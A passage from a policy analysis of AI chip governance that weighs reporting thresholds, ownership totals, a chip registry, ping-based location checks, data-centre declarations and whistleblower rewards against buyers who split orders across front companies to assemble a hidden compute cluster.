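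A criminal group would depend on fronts more than other buyers do, since it cannot buy openly and has no existing data centre to explain a large order. It may be good at disguising who owns a company and where money comes from, but it would struggle to hide the 175 megawatts a Grok 4-size cluster uses or recruit the engineers to run it. A treaty-size cluster is a more realistic risk, as it needs only 37 servers and perhaps a handful of skilled people. Independent researchers with strong convictions might also attempt a cluster of that size or smaller. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. About half of the new techniques behind two leading models of 2024 came from experiments that needed less computing power than a cluster of that size provides.

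## Which reporting rules would make splitting harder, and what they cost

A registry that listed the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip would do more against splitting than a lower threshold for reporting orders. Inspectors could check where the chips were, no matter how many buyers had split the purchase. But a registry would also create the most work for honest owners, and at first it would be missing millions of chips sold before it began. Most of the other rules in the table are less burdensome, but each closes a narrower loophole.

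| Rule | Gap it closes | Who must act | How it fails | Burden on lawful buyers and sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold per order | Orders just below the old limit | Sellers | Buyers add fronts or shrink orders | More universities and small firms appear in reports |
| Running total per owner | Orders spread over time, sellers or subsidiaries | Sellers and one agency that adds up sales | Fronts have no recorded link to the buyer | Firms document their owners; universities combine departments' orders |
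| Chip registry | Split orders of any size | Chipmakers, owners and inspectors | Old chips, false entries and countries that stay out | Owners record every move and repair |
| Notice of resale | Used chips that change hands unseen | Both parties to the sale | Private sales go unreported | Paperwork for each second-hand sale |
| Location checks | Chips moved to another country | Chipmakers and owners | Chips are offline or too old | Owners install software or accept visits |
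| Data-centre declarations | Clusters in commercial data centres | Operators | Sites stay undeclared; operators don't know tenants' chips | Mostly on operators and their tenants |
| Whistleblower rewards | Schemes with convincing paperwork | Insiders and the agency that pays them | Few people know, or there is no fine to share | Low, apart from mistaken tips |
| Market monitoring and undercover work | Dealers who ask no questions | Police and intelligence agencies | Hidden buyers avoid the open market | Lawful dealers may receive test orders |

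### Lower thresholds

Lowering a reporting threshold exposes buyers who had kept their orders just below it. A hidden buyer could respond by placing smaller orders or using more front companies. Even if the threshold fell to a single chip, each report would name a front company rather than the buyer behind it.

The burden of a reporting rule depends on how many lawful buyers its threshold catches. There is no public count of organisations by the number of chips they own, so we can only estimate this roughly. A few large technology companies hold most of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Suppose that everyone else holds 8 million, and that the number of owners halves each time the size of the holding doubles, so that half as many own more than 32 chips as own more than 16. The next table shows the results under this assumption, and if the number of owners falls more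 slowly or more quickly.

| Owners left each time the holding doubles | Owners worldwide with more than 16 | Owners worldwide with more than 750 |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 13,000 | 600 |
| 50% | 47,000 | 1,000 |
| 44% | 98,000 | 1,000 |

The figure for 750 chips is fairly stable, but the figure for 16 depends heavily on the number of small owners, which is a guess. If the large companies held 80 percent of all chips instead of 60, both middle estimates would fall by about half.

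If each owner spent 20 hours a year on reports, the middle estimates imply that reporting would take the equivalent of about 500 full-time jobs at a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and 11 at a threshold of 750. Much of the extra work would fall on universities and small firms, since one server with eight B200s exceeds the lower threshold. But the higher threshold would let a single buyer obtain a treaty-size cluster of 293 H100s without any report. Using the lower threshold to cover clusters of that size would require roughly 47 times as many buyers to report.

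### Running totals for each owner

A regulator could instead add up each buyer's purchases over several years. Sellers would report every sale to one agency and name the buyer's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the buyer. A company that bought ten chips a month from different dealers would pass the 16-chip threshold in its second month. The agency would still miss front companies whose recorded owners had no tie to the hidden buyer.

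Such a rule would be awkward for universities because they have no shareholders and their departments often buy equipment separately. A university could own more than 16 chips without any laboratory owning more than one server, so it would need a central office to keep count. For small firms, it would be hard to decide who counts as an owner. If any investor's stake counted as ownership, the agency would combine the purchases of every start-up in a venture fund's portfolio.

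Total purchases also overstate how many chips a buyer owns. A laboratory that buys 12 H100s, sells them and buys 12 more has bought 24 but owns 12. To correct the total, the agency would need to know about sales and disposals, and would then be collecting much of what a registry contains.

### How a registry changes the problem

A registry would have the manufacturer record each chip when it left the factory, and each later owner add a name and address. Nineteen fronts could buy the 293 chips for a treaty-size cluster without any of them exceeding a sales threshold of 16, but a registry would list all 293 chips at 19 addresses. Once the chips were brought together, the fronts would have to either register the new address, which would reveal the cluster, or leave 293 false entries that inspectors could find.

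Splitting the order no longer hides the chips, and each additional front gives inspectors another address where they could find chips missing. If inspectors visited a random 5 percent of owners each year, they would have a 62 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 19 fronts, and would almost certainly visit at least one if there were 193. On the middle estimate above, about 93,000 owners worldwide would have at least eight chips. Visiting 5 percent of them a year would take a little over 40 inspectors if each visit took two working days.

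Inspectors would have to test the machines and read their serial numbers, since prosecutors say the Supermicro smugglers left replicas behind. If a front company's chips were missing, investigators would know which serial numbers to look for elsewhere, though this would not identify the hidden buyer.

The registry would go out of date unless owners also gave notice of every resale. The rules could encourage this by holding the seller responsible for a chip until the buyer confirmed the transfer. If somebody sold a server without telling the registry, the last registered owner would have to explain where it had gone. Dealers who buy servers in bulk and sell them one at a time would file the most notices. Letting them upload existing stock lists would reduce the work, but a small dealer in single cards might have no such lists.

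### Where a registry would be incomplete

The registry's largest gap is chips sold before it began. Manufacturers' records could identify many of the first buyers of these chips, but not everyone who bought them later. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and police agencies search for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory declarations, power monitoring and short-notice inspections.

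The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, unregistered chips sold before the registry began would make up a third of the stock after one year and a ninth after two, but their number would fall much more slowly. A treaty-size cluster needs only 37 older servers, so a registry could cover nearly all of the world's computing power and still miss a cluster that size.

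Owners could also hide working chips by falsely reporting them as scrapped. At the annual failure rates of 6 to 9 percent mentioned earlier, 1.2 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents would fail each year in a stock of 20 million. If owners reported all of them scrapped and one report in a hundred was false, 12,000 to 18,000 working H100-equivalents would leave the registry each year, enough for at least 40 treaty-size clusters. The registry could require owners to return dead chips to the manufacturer or an approved recycler. When a repairer replaces a part that carries the serial number, someone must also link the old number to the new one, or an honest owner will appear to have lost a chip.

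Inspectors would have no right to visit a country that had not joined. The registry would show when a chip left for such a country, and anyone who later brought it back would have to explain its history. The registry would contain little information about chips that smugglers had already taken there or that a non-member made for itself.

A registry with accurate addresses would also be valuable to thieves and foreign spies. Officials could limit the damage by keeping exact addresses separate from owners' names and recording who looked at them. They would still need a way to combine addresses and names to find a group of front companies.

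### Location checks built into chips

Automatic location checks could replace some physical inspections. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to find a chip: physical inspections, inspections by post or by video, inventory software and geolocation. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a form of geolocation, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

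In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds the method less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls. It recommends combining the method with a central chip registry.

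CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. But the researchers warn that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and they would keep inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

These checks are better suited to catching exports to China than to finding a cluster assembled within one country. A ping delay can place a chip within a few hundred kilometres of Singapore, which rules out Beijing but doesn't show whether 19 companies have put their servers in the same Singapore warehouse. To find that out, a monitor would need precise addresses and inspectors to check them. Some lawfully owned machines, such as a university's offline servers for medical data, could not answer a ping and would need inspections too.

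Older chips are also harder to check. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia planned its location feature for Blackwell chips, such as the B200, because they have better security functions. Nvidia was still exploring ways to support older chips such as the H100 and A100, which are the most likely to be on the used market.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

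The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, and senators had added a companion version to their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had by then agreed to include it in the final defence package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century.

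The Chip Security Act would let officials choose how to detect diverted chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the version that the House committee approved, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Periodic inspections or ping-based checks would qualify. Rehman objects that the text does not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Eastland says that inventory monitoring would also be acceptable, although CSET's researchers did not find inventory software secure enough.

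The committee's text covers only chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover a group that bought its chips and assembled its cluster inside the United States.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

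Nvidia's actions are stronger evidence that tracking is feasible. In December 2025 it described a monitoring service, later called Fleet Intelligence, as optional. It made the service generally available in May 2026. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the service so that US officials could audit the identity and location of their chips. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 processors. That is probably no more than 2 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the service is still unproven at full scale.

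The requirement would miss most of the fronts in a splitting scheme, because it does not cover ordinary companies or universities, or any buyer in the United States. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Critics also doubt that location is useful on its own. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving a US company or an intermediary with ties to China, and that finding out which it is would take extensive checks and cooperation between countries. This is a good reason to combine location checks with ownership records, but a weaker reason to reject the checks, since a chip found in the wrong country is still a useful lead.

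Some also fear that governments will use the technology to spy or to disable chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Nvidia says its processors have no backdoors, kill switches or hardware tracking technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, answers that companies would hold the location data and alert officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

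That safeguard would be difficult to keep in a system meant to catch splitting, because the system has to compare records from many companies. An independent body could compare them and pass on only suspicious groups, but it would still hold far more information than any company would under the Act.

Some lawful sellers already find the export rules burdensome. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that sells servers in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that the November licence rules had added time-consuming compliance work for customers who had already passed background checks. He would readily adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if it helped those customers get approval. Location checks of this kind might therefore reduce the burden on honest sellers if regulators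 accepted them in place of other paperwork.

### Data-centre declarations and Malaysia's plan

Requiring data-centre operators to report the chips on their sites would help a monitor find a cluster after its owner had assembled it. Malaysia plans to make operators disclose chip imports and electricity use, but only for chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The requirement was not yet in force, and Malaysia's Digital Ministry expected to present its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, subject to government approval.

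Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some people had rented space in the country's data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). This is a problem for any rule that relies on operators' declarations. Many operators offer colocation, providing the building and power while their customers own the machines. An analyst told The Straits Times that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the chips, and that most are bound by confidentiality agreements. The analyst recommended a secure reporting channel to protect customers' commercial information.

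Electricity figures would be a weak check on the declarations. If a tenant removed 293 H100s from a 50-megawatt site, the site's power use would fall by about 0.7 percent, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. The Tom's Hardware article *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* criticises the plan for this reason and for its lack of physical audits. Johari did not say whether operators would have to list serial numbers. If they had to, Malaysia could compare the lists with manufacturers' records instead of inferring the number of chips from electricity use.

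A small cluster could also run outside a commercial data centre. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating. Officials could inspect all of them, but could not easily inspect every office, factory or university with room for 37 servers.

### Rewards and undercover work

Rewards can lead whistleblowers to expose a scheme whose sales records look perfect. If a court fined the owners of a treaty-size cluster $9 million to $12 million, the cost of new servers for it, an informant paid at the Securities and Exchange Commission's rates could receive $0.9 million to $3.6 million. But the informant might get nothing if the group had no money left to pay the fine, so a chip programme might need to guarantee a minimum reward. Scher also suggests anonymous reporting channels, and asylum for informants and their families.

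The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, proposed rewards for reporting chip smuggling. Such rewards would place little burden on universities and small firms beyond answering mistaken or malicious tips. Eastland does not list the Act among the chip bills in the December defence package.

Police can also look for hidden buyers directly. Scher proposes sting operations, which could test chip sellers as well as researchers, and the use of financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. Investigators could also watch online markets for sellers with no clear source of stock, as researchers have done in China. Even a few stings might make dealers more careful, because they could not be sure who a customer was. An honest dealer might waste some time on a test order, and courts in many countries would limit how far officers could go in encouraging a sale.

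US officials have already tried a related method. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that they secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they thought were likely to go to China. A tracker in one small order could lead investigators to the building where a group was collecting all its chips, even if they knew of none of the group's other front companies. They would first need a reason to suspect that order, such as a tip, a false registry entry or a mismatch in payments.
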